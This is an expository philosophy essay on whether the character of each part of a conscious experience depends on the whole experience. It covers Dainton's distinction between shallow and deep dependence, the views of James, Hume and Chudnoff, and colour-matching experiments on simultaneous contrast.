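# Holism and atomism about the character of the parts of experience

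## What the question is

At most waking moments a person experiences several things together. Someone on a garden bench may see a tree, hear a church bell and feel an ache in one knee, all as parts of a single experience. Philosophers of mind disagree about how the character of each part, such as how the bell sounds or how the tree looks to that person, relates to the whole. Atomists think that each part has a character it could have had alongside different parts or on its own. Holists think that some or all of the parts have the character they do because of the whole. The disagreement has a long history in both philosophy and psychology.

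Dainton (2010), in *Phenomenal Holism*, grants that the holist's doctrine "can easily seem obscure or implausible", and a simple test of his shows why. Someone attends to one region of a plain shaded expanse, such as a grey wall, then covers another region with a sheet of paper and asks whether the first region looks any different. They can try the same test across the senses by imagining that a drill starts up in the street while they look at the grey. Most people say no in both cases. The scene has lost a patch of grey or gained a noise, but the region they are attending to seems to look just as it did.

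The test is rough because it compares how the wall looks now with how it looked a moment ago, and half of it happens only in imagination. The psychologist and philosopher William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), thought people were very bad at telling whether two sensations received at different times are exactly alike, so a small change might go unnoticed. Still, the answer comes easily, and an atomist can fairly say that atomism predicts it.

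In 1889 the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer devised a figure that suggests the opposite answer. A horizontal line looks longer when a pair of short fins at each end spreads outwards, like the tail of an arrow, and shorter when the fins fold back over the line, like an arrowhead, although its length on the paper stays the same. The figure is usually shown as two equal lines, one with each sort of fin. As in Dainton's procedure, we attend to one part, alter the rest, and see whether the first part looks different, which here it does. James treated the general fact as familiar, remarking in 1890 that certain lines in a figure change the apparent form of the others.

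Psychologists disagree about where the effect comes from. One line of research, more than a century old, ties it to the society in which a person grew up, and in particular to how much carpentry they saw. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue against that account (the acronym stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies). The philosophical question is whether and how the line's apparent length depends, at the moment of looking, on the rest of the experience, including the seen fins. The answer does not depend on whether upbringing explains why fins affect how long a line looks.

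Neither example decides between the two views. A holist may accept the example of the grey wall and claim only that some parts of some experiences depend on their surroundings. An atomist may grant that the fins make the line look longer, but point out that a slightly longer line without fins would presumably look just as long. Whether that reply is good enough depends on the form of dependence the holist has in mind.

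### Character, whole and part

One example can carry all the terms that the dispute needs. A person hears a bell while seeing a tree.

The *phenomenal character* of an experience is what it is like for a subject to have it. A microphone can register the pitch and loudness of the bell, but the phenomenal character of hearing the bell is how it sounds to the listener. In 1971 the philosopher Timothy Sprigge explained consciousness in these terms, as what one characterises when one tries to say what it is like to be a certain thing in a certain situation. Holists make a claim about the hearing of the bell. They accept that the bell itself does not change when the listener turns towards a tree.

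Two experiences are *co-conscious* when a subject has them together, as when one person both hears the bell and sees the tree. It is not enough that they happen at the same time. If one person hears the bell with her eyes shut while a deaf man beside her sees the tree, nobody experiences the bell with the tree. James made the point with the example of a lecture room full of thoughts, each of which belongs with certain others and with none besides.

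Her *total experience*, or *conscious field*, is everything she experiences together at that time, including the bell, the tree, the ache in her knee, the pressure of the bench and her mood. This definition assumes that all these things are co-conscious with one another. Suppose instead that the bell were co-conscious with the tree, and the tree with the ache, but the bell were not co-conscious with the ache. Then there would be no single set of things that she experienced all together. Some philosophers argue that such an arrangement is possible, and Dainton cites Michael Lockwood in this connection. Dainton himself tentatively argues that if the bell is co-conscious with the tree, and the tree with the ache, then the bell is co-conscious with the ache. In that case, a total experience is a whole in which every part is co-conscious with every other.

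An *experiential part* is any element that one can distinguish within a total experience, such as the sound of the bell, the sight of the tree, or the sight of a single branch. Dainton counts any combination of parts as an experience, so the sound of the bell taken with the green of one leaf would qualify. (He compares the doctrine, in the metaphysics of material things, that any collection of objects makes up a further object, however scattered its members are.) This definition leaves open whether the parts of an experience can exist separately, as the parts of a clock can. A definition that said they can would settle the question for the atomist without argument. James held that what people call simple sensations result from "discriminative attention", often pushed very far. If he was right, the ability to pick out the bell from the rest of the field does not show whether the sound could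 occur without the rest.

If the listener shuts her eyes, her total experience changes, since it no longer contains a tree. Atomists have no reason to deny that hearing the bell while seeing the tree differs from hearing it without seeing the tree. They and the holists disagree about whether the sound of the bell itself, the particular quality it has for her, could be exactly the same once the tree is gone from her experience.

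### The two views and their ancestry

Atomism is the view that the character of each basic part of a total experience could occur unchanged in a different whole or alone. Holism is the view that the character of some or all parts depends on the whole.

Atomism is a claim only about the basic elements of experience. An atomist can therefore accept that the sight of the entire Müller-Lyer figure could hardly occur without any experience of fins, since the fins are part of the figure. The claim leaves open how small the basic elements are. They may be as large as the sight of a whole tree or as small as a speck of green. Holism can be a claim about some or all parts of experience, so it varies in strength. Sprigge believed that every part of every unified experience depends on its whole. Someone who thinks this is true of the line between its fins, but not of the grey wall, is a much more modest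 holist, and evidence for the modest view may do little to support Sprigge's.

Atomism has its roots in the empiricist view that experience consists of simple elements and their combinations. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke wrote that the qualities of a thing are blended together in the thing itself, but the ideas they produce "enter by the senses simple and unmixed". A hand feels both softness and warmth in the same piece of wax, for example, and the coldness and hardness of a piece of ice are, according to Locke, as distinct in the mind as the smell and whiteness of a lily. Locke claims here only that the ideas are distinct, which is weaker than atomism, because two distinct ideas might still affect each other's character. Atomism adds that the elements stay the same in every combination. James attributed this further claim to the tradition when he described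 Locke's simple ideas as "mental atoms or molecules". The view that holists attack therefore comes partly from its critics' description of it.

James, the most vivid of those critics, complained in *The Stream of Consciousness* (1892), a chapter of his shorter textbook, that most books on psychology build the higher states of mind from simple sensations, as masons build houses from bricks. He thought David Hume's followers had turned the mind into a row of ideas laid side by side like dominoes. The image fits the atomist's view because a domino has the same spots whatever lies beside it.

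An atomist can accept James's best-known sentence against atomism, "No one ever had a simple sensation by itself." Even if nobody ever hears a bell without experiencing something else, it does not follow that the bell would sound different alone. James needs evidence that other experiences affect a sensation's character, and he offers some. Silence is delicious after noise, and a note sounds different depending on whether the singer is going up or down the scale. These two examples concern what came just before, whereas the lines in a figure are present together. James drew the bold conclusion from such facts that no state of mind ever recurs exactly, which is a separate claim with its own difficulties.

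In a 1993 book on James and the English idealist F. H. Bradley, Sprigge found the same thought in both men, that the whole of an experience affects the character of each of its elements. They shared this thought although James was a psychologist describing the flow of thought and Bradley a metaphysician who believed that reality is ultimately one. Sprigge also defended Bradley's view of reality, and concluded that all experiences join together in a single cosmic experience. Dainton sets that conclusion aside and examines only the case Sprigge drew from experience itself. A person can accept that the bell sounds as it does partly because of the tree without taking any view about the cosmos.

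### What hangs on the answer

The dispute bears on how to study experience. James recommended what he called the analytic method, which starts with the total state of mind, which everyone knows, and lets analysis find the elementary parts "if such exist". He opposed starting with the parts and explaining the whole as their sum. *The Quilt of Consciousness* (Bayne 2010) describes a similar division in present-day research. Atomists will tend to look for the mechanism behind each element of consciousness. Holists will doubt that this can succeed and will look instead for whatever produces the entire field of consciousness.

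Some theories of the brain are closer to atomism and others to holism. The neuroscientists Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels propose that each node of the visual system generates its own "micro-consciousness", such as one for colour and another for motion. If they are right, researchers could explain the experience of colour by studying the colour node, without first studying the rest of the brain. Bayne takes Bernard Baars's global workspace theory to suggest a more holistic picture. In that theory, many processors compete and the winner broadcasts its information throughout the brain.

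Bayne, though, uses "atomism" and "holism" for a dispute about whether the elements are conscious independently of the field, which is distinct from any question about their character. The sound of the bell might be conscious only as part of some total experience or other, and still be the same sound in every total experience that contains it. The two kinds of dependence also have different consequences for research. If only character depends on the whole, an experimenter who plays a tone to a volunteer in a dark, quiet room can still study a conscious experience, but it may not have the character that the same tone produces in a busy street. Where the dependence resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, this problem is manageable, because one can vary the fins and measure what happens to the line. It would be much worse if the experience in the street had a character that could not occur in the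 quiet room at all.

The other large consequence concerns whether parts of a mind could exist on their own, a question Dainton takes up in *The Phenomenal Self* (2008). If a surgeon could isolate the tissue that supports the listener's hearing of the bell and keep it working as before, would there still be an experience of a bell, and would it have the character it had when it occurred with the experience of the tree? Atomism allows that such a character could occur alone, but leaves open whether this tissue is enough to produce it. Holism, if it applies to the sound of the bell, gives a reason to doubt that the experience could survive the operation unaltered, however well the tissue worked.

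The same difficulty arises in the opposite direction for anyone who thinks that a mind could have other minds as its parts. Roelofs defends that possibility in *Combining Minds* and counts the unity and interdependence of each subject's experiential field among the major problems for it. In the example, one component of the listener's mind might be a subject that hears the bell and experiences nothing else. If the sound that the whole person hears owes its character to the tree, it is hard to see how the component could have that very experience, since it does not experience the tree. Roelofs answers with a framework meant to explain the unity of the field while letting the component experiences belong to distinct component subjects.

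## Kinds of dependence between a part and its whole

How serious a problem holism is for component minds depends on the sense in which the sound of the bell owes its character to the experience of the tree. Seeing the tree might just happen to make the bell sound a little softer. If so, a slightly quieter bell heard with no tree in view might sound exactly the same, and a component that hears only the bell could have the same experience. But if a sound with exactly that character can occur only in someone who is also experiencing a tree, no change to the bell would give that component the experience.

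### Shallow and deep dependence

In *Phenomenal Holism*, Dainton distinguishes shallow from deep dependence. A part depends *shallowly* on the rest of an experience if changing the rest would change the part, but a part with exactly this character could still occur in a different whole. It depends *deeply* if a part with exactly this character could occur only in a whole of this kind. In *Stream of Consciousness* (2000), Dainton called these relations weak and strong impingement. His definition of weak impingement also allowed a part's character to occur outside any larger whole.

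Both relations concern what is possible, and symbols make them easier to compare. Take the Müller-Lyer line with outward fins, and let *a* be whichever experience the viewer has of the line in a given situation. Qx means "x has exactly this character" (here, the exact length the line appears to have), and Rx means "x occurs in surroundings of this kind" (here, beside outward fins). The sign ¬ means "not", □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly". ∀x means "for every experience x" and ∃x means "there is an experience x". A > B means "if A had been the case, B would have been the case".

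Shallow dependence: (¬Ra > ¬Qa) and ◇∃x(Qx and ¬Rx)

The line would not have looked exactly this long without the outward fins, but something could look exactly this long without outward fins.

Deep dependence: □∀x(if Qx, then Rx)

In words: necessarily, whenever something looks exactly this long, it does so beside outward fins.

Deep dependence entails the first half of the shallow claim, because if nothing could look this long without the fins, then this line would not have looked this long without them. The second half of the shallow claim denies deep dependence. People who disagree about which relation holds can therefore agree that the fins make a difference, and an experiment that shows a part changing with its surroundings does not settle their disagreement. They need to know whether the same character can occur in different surroundings. One exact match would refute deep dependence,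 but a long search without a match would only make it more likely.

Shallow dependence is compatible with atomism, so an atomist and a holist who claims only shallow dependence can hold the same beliefs about the Müller-Lyer line and differ only in what they stress. But if any basic part depends deeply on its whole, atomism is false.

Some choices of Q and R would make deep dependence trivial. If Q included being heard together with a tree, nothing could have Q without a tree. Dainton avoids this by limiting his claim to local character, meaning familiar intrinsic properties such as colour, shape, timbre and volume. (Global character, which adds what a part is experienced together with, raises a separate argument.) He also sets aside the point, equally true of a heap of stones, that if one part of a whole were missing, that whole would not exist and the remaining parts would no longer be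 parts of it.

A harder problem in choosing R is how similar two wholes must be to count as the same kind. In one passage, Dainton counts two wholes as the same type only if they are indistinguishable overall and each part of one has an exactly similar counterpart in the other. His definition of strong impingement is looser, covering wholes of "the same or similar type". The philosopher Elijah Chudnoff, in *Intellectual Gestalts*, accepts strong impingement as more or less his own view and also requires only that the wholes be largely similar. The standard matters because a part can depend deeply on a broad kind of whole and only shallowly on a narrow one. Suppose a certain apparent length could occur beside fins of any colour, but never without fins. It would depend deeply on the presence of fins, but not deeply on the presence of black fins. Anyone who claims that a part depends deeply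 on its whole therefore needs to specify which features of the whole it depends on.

### How far the dependence reaches

Holism is *complete* if the dependence holds for all parts of all total experiences, and *partial* if it holds only for some. Dainton also counts holism as partial if every total experience has some dependent parts and some independent ones. According to Chudnoff, neither Dainton nor Bayne rejects deep dependence altogether, but both think it is very rare. They are therefore partial holists, and an atomist who wanted to refute them would have to argue against every case of dependence they accept.

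James seems to have believed something close to complete holism. In the *Principles* he quoted James Wills, who wrote in 1846 that even "the most dim shade of perception" modifies the whole existing state to some infinitesimal degree. Dainton illustrates the consequence with a total experience made up of three parts, e1, e2 and e3. If Wills was right, and a part with a different character, e4, had occurred in place of e3, neither e1 nor e2 would have had quite the character it actually has.

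Wills's claim still falls short of complete deep dependence. The bell might sound slightly louder whenever the garden brightens and slightly softer whenever the ache in the knee gets worse. Each change on its own alters the sound, as Wills would expect. But if both happen together, they may cancel out, and then exactly the same sound occurs in a different whole. To get from universal sensitivity to deep dependence, a holist must also make the strong claim that no combination of changes could ever restore the original character. Dainton mentions an even stronger view, which he calls holographic, that each part of an experience somehow reflects the exact character of the whole. He finds it very implausible and knows of nobody who has defended it.

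"Necessarily" can also have a weaker or stronger sense. Suppose the laws that connect brains with experience ensure that this sound never occurs without the sight of a tree. Dainton would call that dependence contingent, since the same sound could occur by itself under different laws. A dependence that is necessary in the strictest sense holds whatever the laws are. Dainton thinks such a dependence would most likely come from the nature of co-conscious experience as such, and would then apply to every part of every experience, although he allows that it might be necessary for some kinds of experience and absent in others. Even a contingent dependence would thwart the surgeon who isolates the tissue that supports the sound of the bell, since no operation can produce that sound on its own if the actual laws forbid it. A philosopher who wants to know what experience is by its nature will care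 more about the strict version.

Finally, a part might depend on a local whole, such as a figure, or on the entire field. The apparent length of the line might depend deeply on the fins but not at all on the bell. An atomist could try to accommodate this by choosing larger atoms. The sight of the whole figure, rather than the seen line, would then count as a basic part, and it could occur unchanged with or without the bell. The theory would still be atomist, but it would have fewer simple elements to work with and would have to explain why some figures cannot be taken apart. If every part depends deeply on the entire field, however, nothing smaller than the field can serve as an atom.

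### Two theses called "phenomenal holism"

Chudnoff uses the name "phenomenal holism" for two theses that differ on several of these distinctions. In *Intellectual Gestalts* it is the thesis that some phenomenal characters can belong only to experiences that are parts of certain wholes. In *Gurwitsch's Phenomenal Holism* (Chudnoff 2012), named after the philosopher Aron Gurwitsch, it is the thesis that all the partial experiences a subject has at a time depend on the subject's total experience at that time. The first thesis is narrower because it concerns only some phenomenal characters and allows the whole to be as small as the experience of a drawing.

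The narrower thesis does not entail the broader one. Suppose that a certain apparent length can occur only beside fins, while the ache in the knee would feel the same whatever else one experienced. Then some characters occur only in certain wholes, as the narrower thesis requires, but the ache does not depend on the total experience. The examples in *Intellectual Gestalts* are mostly simple drawings whose parts look different in different settings. A reader who finds them convincing does not yet have a reason to accept the conclusion about Gurwitsch.

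Chudnoff has metaphysical dependence in mind, and he uses the example of an illegally parked car to distinguish it from causal dependence. The driver's carelessness may have caused the car to be parked illegally, but the car is parked illegally in virtue of being next to a fire hydrant, where the law forbids parking. Similarly, he thinks an experience exists in virtue of the whole it belongs to, whatever caused it.

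The example also shows that metaphysical dependence does not guarantee deep dependence. Another car may be illegally parked because it blocks a driveway, with no hydrant nearby. Similarly, two experiences might have exactly the same character in virtue of quite different wholes. Chudnoff's argument for the broader thesis relies on the idea that an experience gets part of its character from how central or marginal it is to what the subject is attending to. Even if that is right, a sound can be at the centre of attention in many different fields. Deep dependence requires the further claim that this character could not have come about in any other way. Chudnoff makes that claim about the parts of certain figures, but it needs support beyond the general fact that parts depend metaphysically on their wholes.

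Chudnoff also distinguishes holism from what he calls phenomenal monism, which adds that the total experience does not depend on any of its parts. He thinks this added claim is hard to justify. Parts and whole might depend on each other, so a holist need not treat the total experience as the one basic experience.

### This very experience, or one exactly like it

Holists often talk as if one and the same part feels one way in this whole and would have felt another way in that one. Chudnoff noticed that this way of talking leads to a contradiction if experiences have their characters essentially. His example is a diamond shape that looks different in two line drawings, but the Müller-Lyer line will do as well. A person sees the line with outward fins, and might instead have seen the same line with inward fins. Three claims about her actual experience of the line look plausible:

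1. It could have been part of the experience of the figure with inward fins.
2. If it had been, it would have had a different character.
3. It has its character essentially, so that it could not have existed with any other.

The three claims cannot all be true. If the first two are true, this very experience could belong to the other whole, and it would have a different character there. But according to the third, it could not exist with a different character.

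Chudnoff gives up the first claim. He regards the third as non-negotiable, which is reasonable if an experience is just an instance of a particular way of feeling, as he assumes in the paper on Gurwitsch. If the fins had pointed inward, then, the person would have had a different experience of the line, similar in many respects to the actual one but not identical to it. The actual experience could not have been part of that other whole, and to this extent the particular dated experience (the token) depends on the whole it is in.

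It does not follow that the experience's character depends deeply on the whole. Suppose somebody draws a longer line with inward fins and adjusts it until it looks exactly as long as the first line did. If a perfect match is possible, the second experience is a duplicate of the first in a different kind of surroundings. Nothing in the triad rules this out. Claim 2 holds whether the dependence is shallow or deep, so anyone who accepts claim 3 must give up claim 1 either way. Some philosophers would rather give up claim 3. If an experience is an event in the brain, perhaps that same event could have felt different alongside other experiences. These philosophers can keep claim 1, but they face the same question about whether a duplicate could occur in a different whole.

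Philosophers also count tokens in different ways, which is another reason not to rest the dispute on them. Dainton identifies a token experience by its exact character, the time when it occurs and its physical basis. Bayne (2010), in *Phenomenal Unity*, identifies it by the subject who has it, the time and the phenomenal property involved. Suppose that complete deep dependence holds, so that nothing in the listener's field could have felt different without the bell's sounding different too. If a different patch of her brain had produced the ache in her knee, and the ache had felt exactly the same, it would have been a different token by Dainton's criteria but the same token by Bayne's.

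On Dainton's way of counting, this would have been a different token ache. She would also have had a different total experience, since a total experience is just its parts and the way they are organised. But the bell would have sounded the same, because the new ache felt just like the old one. So the same hearing of the bell could have belonged to either of two total experiences. Dainton concludes that parts whose characters depend on one another are sensitive to each other's types but not to their identity as tokens. On Bayne's way of counting, the ache would have been the same token, since it had the same subject, time and character, so the hearing of the bell could have belonged to only one total experience.

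The facts about how things feel are the same in both descriptions, but the hearing of the bell is tied to one particular whole on Bayne's scheme and not on Dainton's. Bayne doubts that there is a single correct way to count experiences. If he is right, a philosopher could create or remove this sort of dependence by counting experiences differently, so James and the atomists cannot have been arguing about it. Their question is whether a *type*, a character that many tokens may share, can occur in different wholes.

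Dainton also distinguishes the dependence of parts on wholes from the dependence of wholes on parts. He thinks that a total experience could not have had different parts, and compares it to a mass of water. The mass would not be the same if it consisted of different water, but each cupful could exist without the rest. An atomist can accept that experiences are like the water in both respects.

### Counting the characters

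An invented example illustrates how much the answer about types matters. A creature has two senses, hearing and sight. An experimenter plays it one of ten tones while showing it one of ten colours, and each of the 100 possible pairs gives it a different total experience.

If there is no dependence, the creature's experiences contain ten sounds and ten colours, and these 20 characters combine freely to form the 100 fields. If there is complete deep dependence of the strictest sort, no character occurs in more than one field, so the two part-characters in each field make 200 in all. A tone that the experimenter regards as single gives the creature ten different sounds, one for each colour.

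| Form of dependence | Sounds | Colours | Part-characters | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Shallow (one possible version) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Deep, but only of sounds on colours | 100 | 10 | 110 | 100 |
| Complete and deep | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

In the shallow case, the third tone played with red might sound the same as the fourth tone played with green. The colours affect which sound the creature hears, but it always hears one of the same ten sounds. A list of the sounds' characters would therefore be the same whether the dependence was shallow or absent. To detect shallow dependence, we have to know which tone and colour produced each sound.

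The gap widens quickly with more senses. With five senses of ten characters each, atomism needs 50 characters to produce 100,000 fields, whereas complete deep dependence needs 500,000 characters. This does not support atomism, since nothing guarantees that minds use few characters, and the 500,000 might vary according to a simple rule. But the difference affects what a creature, or someone studying it, can learn from a limited sample. If atomism is true, someone who knows the two-sense creature's 20 characters and how they combine can work out all 100 of its fields. If complete deep dependence holds, someone who has experienced the third tone with red has not thereby experienced how it sounds with green, and would need another source for a rule that predicts that sound.

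### Two neighbouring questions

Holists and atomists both assume that experiences have parts, which some philosophers deny. Michael Tye holds that a person has just one experience between waking and falling into dreamless sleep. He compares it to a cloud, which contains smaller collections of water droplets that are not themselves clouds. Bayne replies that experiences are events, and that events often contain events of the same kind, as a battle may contain smaller battles. He thinks that someone who has one headache in the morning and another in the evening has had two headache experiences, and that the stream of consciousness is very hard to describe without distinguishing them.

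John Searle suspects that the sound of a brook and the sight of a computer screen are modifications of a single conscious field rather than its building blocks. Bayne shares this suspicion but still speaks of parts, in the neutral sense introduced earlier. In *Experiential parts*, Chuard (2023) warns that the disagreement between atomists and holists may be partly verbal if atomists use "part" to mean something from which the whole is built and holists use it to mean something derived from the whole. He therefore defines the temporal parts of an experience by the phenomenal and representational properties that they share with it at a given time, and leaves open what explains those properties.

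Chuard's atomists hold that the smallest parts completely determine the properties of the whole, and his holists deny it. A view about whether parts or wholes are more basic does not settle whether a character can recur, or how many characters there are. In the invented case, someone might follow Searle and regard each of the 100 fields as a single thing that the experimenter's stimuli modify in two ways. The same 20 modifications might still recur across the fields, much as a dent of one shape can appear in many sheets of metal. The parts might also fully determine the whole even if none of them could occur outside it.

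The other neighbouring question is what makes a quality the quality it is. On the *quality-space view*, a quality is defined by its similarities to all other possible qualities. Red is red because it is closer to orange than to green, and so on through the whole range of colours. This view differs from holism because, although each quality depends on others, those others need not be present in the experience. Red has the same place in the range whether a person sees only red or sees it in a crowded market. In the invented case, each tone might be the sound it is because of its place among the ten tones, and still combine unchanged with any colour, as the atomist expects. A holist about total experiences can reject the quality-space view and hold that each of the 200 characters is what it is independently of any characters outside its own field.

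The two views can also lead to different predictions. Suppose a woman is looking at a uniform red wall when she permanently loses the ability to see green, without noticing the loss. Her experience contained no green, so nothing else in her field has changed, and a holist about the field has no reason to expect the red to look different. But some versions of the quality-space view define the range by what a person can tell apart, and on those versions the red has lost some of the relations that made it the quality it was.

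## Whether the same quality can recur in different surroundings

Atomism requires that the red of the wall, or the sound of the bell, could occur unchanged alongside different experiences. David Hume thought that a general principle guaranteed this. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) he wrote that "whatever objects are distinguishable are separable by the thought and imagination", and he counted perceptions among these objects. He also held that whatever we clearly conceive is possible. On the garden bench, the listener can tell the sound of the bell from the sight of the tree. By Hume's principle she can conceive of the sound without the sight, so the sound could exist without the sight. Hume applied this reasoning to all perceptions and concluded that each could exist with nothing else to support it.

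The weak point is the step from distinguishing to conceiving. When the listener imagines the bell with no tree in view, she certainly imagines a bell, but a holist will ask how she knows that she is imagining exactly the sound she now hears. If the tree makes a slight difference to the sound, she may leave that difference out without noticing.

One of Hume's own examples raises another difficulty. We can distinguish the white of a marble globe from its round shape, but we cannot imagine the white with no shape at all. Hume's explanation was that we compare the globe with a black globe and a white cube, and notice that it resembles each in a different way. So we can sometimes distinguish two features that cannot be separated, and an atomist has to show that the bell and the tree are not related as the white and the roundness are. The atomist can answer that people hear bells with their eyes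 shut, whereas nobody sees a white that has no extent. This is a good answer, but it relies on people's experience of hearing bells in different circumstances rather than on Hume's principle.

### Recognising the same shade

A person with absolute pitch can recognise the A of a tuning fork in the middle of a symphony, and a decorator may recognise the green of a client's front door on a stranger's coat. An atomist can argue that the simplest and best explanation is that the same quality has occurred in two very different total experiences. If this has happened even once, that quality does not depend deeply on the whole in which it first occurred.

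James denied that the same quality ever recurs. In the *Principles* he wrote that "no state once gone can recur and be identical with what it was before". He thought that only the object recurs, such as the same note or the same green in the paint. On his account, we overlook differences between our sensations because we use them to identify things. The grass outside his window looked to him the same green in the sun as in the shade, although a painter would have had to paint the sunlit part bright yellow and the shaded part dark brown.

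James also argued that because every sensation leaves the brain slightly altered, an identical sensation could recur only in a brain that had somehow lost the alteration. He made the very strong assumption that every change in the brain, however small, brings a corresponding change in feeling. Molecules in a brain cell come and go all the time, and James gave no reason to think that each replacement affects how a bell sounds. Even if he was right that no total state ever recurs, the parts of a total state might, just as the same letters recur on pages that all differ. James would have rejected the comparison because he did not believe that a total state is composed of elements, but that is the claim he needs to prove.

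His claim also differs from deep dependence. It is about what in fact happens, and a quality that never recurs might still have been able to recur. Conversely, a quality that depends deeply on its whole can recur whenever the whole does. So even a proven recurrence would not help the atomist unless the surroundings were different the second time.

The better reply to the argument from recognition is that recognition needs only close similarity. Figures in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?* (Papineau 2015) show how loose the similarity could be. People can detect differences among well over a million coloured surfaces when they compare them side by side, but most can reliably judge sameness and difference among only a few dozen when they see them one after the other. If, as most philosophers suppose, each of the million surfaces produces its own colour experience and memory then loses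 the detail, each shade that a person can recognise would cover tens of thousands of different experiences. The decorator could then recognise the green of the door even if it would look different from the green on the coat when the two were side by side.

An atomist may object that similarity requires something repeatable, since two sounds that are alike share some feature, such as pitch. But Hume, himself an atomist, held that blue and green resemble each other more than blue and scarlet do, although all three are simple and have no common ingredient. If simple qualities can resemble one another without sharing anything, a holist can say that the greens of the door and the coat do too.

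Papineau rejects the assumption that produced those tens of thousands of experiences. He suggests that people have only a limited number of conscious responses to single coloured surfaces. He uses a hundred as an illustration, and expects the true number to vary with training and natural ability. When two surfaces are adjacent, a separate kind of perceptual state registers that they differ, and perhaps that one is redder or brighter. On this view, two slightly different shades of orange may produce the same colour response and still look different side by side.

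If Papineau is right, exact recurrence is hard to avoid, because a person who sees thousands of coloured things in a week has only a hundred or so responses to them. A holist could still insist that what a psychologist counts as a single response feels slightly different in each total experience, but she would need evidence of the variation. The proposal also partly favours holism. The experience of a difference between two oranges belongs to the pair and could not occur with one orange alone. On Papineau's account, it does not derive from separate experiences of each. He describes his proposal as something of a speculative simplification, so neither side can rely on it heavily. It does show that the argument from recognition depends on how finely colour experience varies, which we cannot learn from recognition alone.

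### Matching a colour across surrounds

Side-by-side comparison avoids most of the trouble with memory, and psychologists have long used it to measure how surroundings affect colour. A grey square looks lighter on a black background than on a white one, and slightly yellowish on a blue one, an effect called *simultaneous contrast*. To measure it, an experimenter shows two patches, each in its own surround. One patch is fixed, and the observer adjusts the other until the two look alike. The procedure is called *asymmetric matching* because the surrounds differ.

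Some experiments give the observer more flexible control than others. In *Large enhancement of simultaneous color contrast by white flanking contours*, five participants looked at a thin grey line on a coloured background and adjusted a comparison line with a trackball. Rolling the ball one way changed the comparison line's colour between red and cyan, and rolling it the other way changed its luminance, the amount of light it gave off weighted by the eye's sensitivity.

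Suppose a grey patch looks yellowish on a blue background, and an observer can make a patch on a grey background look exactly the same by adding a little yellow light. The blue background then helps produce the yellowish look but isn't necessary for it, as an atomist would expect.

Ekroll, Faul and Niederée (2004), in *The peculiar nature of simultaneous colour contrast in uniform surrounds*, found many matches that came close to this ideal. Five people compared small discs in two surrounds made up of many differently coloured pieces, one averaging violet-blue and the other white. The experimenters measured how strongly each disc stimulated the cones that respond most to short-wavelength light. For each person, the values for matching discs fell close to a straight line through zero, so their ratio was nearly constant. The ratio was between 1.21 and 1.26 depending on the person, and a straight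 line accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation. People had little or no difficulty finding a setting that satisfied them.

In an asymmetric match, the observer sees both patches at once, so both belong to a single total experience. The match shows that the same colour can occur beside two different backgrounds, but not that it could occur in a different total experience. To test that, the observer would have to see the patches at different times, or someone would have to compare two people's experiences, and the problems about memory and recognition would return. Asymmetric matching is therefore good evidence against deep dependence on the immediate surround, but much weaker evidence against the dependence on the entire field that Sprigge believed in.

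*Color appearance* (Faul, Ekroll and Wendt, 2008) examines a related effect, in which a coloured patch looks more vivid on a plain grey surround than on a multicoloured one. The effect was mainly local and faded quickly as the contrast between patch and surround increased. If this is typical, remote parts of the scene make little difference to how a patch looks, which gives the atomist some support. But a little difference is still a difference, and these observers too were looking at one display at a time.

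### Matches that nobody can make

In Ekroll and colleagues' experiments, observers could not always make two patches match when the surrounds were uniform. In the first experiment, three observers compared square patches in plain coloured surrounds, all of the same luminance. In each session, the observer matched 12 fixed patches three times each. Observers were told to make the two patches look as similar as possible, so the task did not assume that the patches could be made to look the same.

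When observers adjusted a patch in a blue surround to match a pale blue patch in a neutral surround, they chose the same setting for several different pale blues. They made the patch exactly as blue as its surround, so that it vanished. The experimenters propose that a patch in a plain blue surround cannot look blue but less blue than the surround. If it is physically even a little less blue, it seems to split into two layers, one the blue of the surround and the other yellowish. Ekroll, Faul and colleagues had already reported this kind of splitting in *The natural center of chromaticity space is not always achromatic* (2002). An observer who wants a pale blue therefore has to choose between a blue that is too strong and a blue with yellow in it. Two of the three observers nearly always chose the strong blue, while the third sometimes accepted the yellow.

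The argument that these matches are inexact does not rest only on what observers said about them. Write (*a*, A) ~ (*b*, B) for "patch *a* in surround A looks exactly the same colour as patch *b* in surround B". Exact sameness has to obey a simple rule:

If (*a*, A) ~ (*b*, B) and (*a′*, A) ~ (*b*, B), then (*a*, A) ~ (*a′*, A).

The observers matched two different patches, *a* and *a′*, to the same setting *b*, so if both matches were exact, *a* and *a′* should look the same in surround A. The experimenters tested this in the second experiment by putting surround A on both sides. People could readily tell the patches apart, so at least one of the original matches was inexact.

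An accumulation of small errors would not fully explain why the rule fails. Two matches could each be off by an amount too small to see and together produce a difference that is just visible, but this would account only for very small differences between *a* and *a′*. In the first experiment, the range of patches that received a single setting grew as the two surrounds became more different, and unnoticed errors would not explain that growth.

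The result is that people can see a certain pale blue in a neutral surround but not in a plain blue one. This need not be deep dependence, since a quality may be unable to occur in some surroundings without needing any particular ones. People can also match pale blues in multicoloured surrounds that average out to a deeper blue, so the pale blue does not need a surround of any one kind. An atomist can accept that one combination is missing, but she loses the free combination of elements. In the case of the creature with two senses, it is as if the ten tones and ten colours gave only 95 fields, because five of the pairs could not occur.

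The yellowish patch in the blue surround is a harder case for the atomist. The experimenters report that its yellow can look weaker than any yellow they could produce in a neutral surround. A holist may suggest that a yellow this weak, veiled with blue, can exist only with blue around it. The atomist can reply that the observer sees two things in the same place, one of which is a bluish layer that continues the surround. The colour of the patch would then be a compound, and atomism is a claim only about basic parts. She can also point out that the search for a match was narrow. The experimenters kept the luminance fixed and never paired a plain surround with a multicoloured one, although transparent layers appear in many other kinds of display.

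The number of ways an observer can adjust the patch also matters, as a study of greys shows. In *Brightness and Darkness as Perceptual Dimensions*, Vladusich, Lucassen and Cornelissen (2007) showed six people a grey ring with a black disc inside it and a white background outside. The ring had a luminance of 30 candelas per square metre, the disc 10 and the background 90. A second ring had a disc and background closer to grey, for example 25 and 36. People adjusted the luminance of the second ring to match the first, then rated from 1 to 10 how possible a perfect match was. Ratings were lower when the contrast differed more between the two displays.

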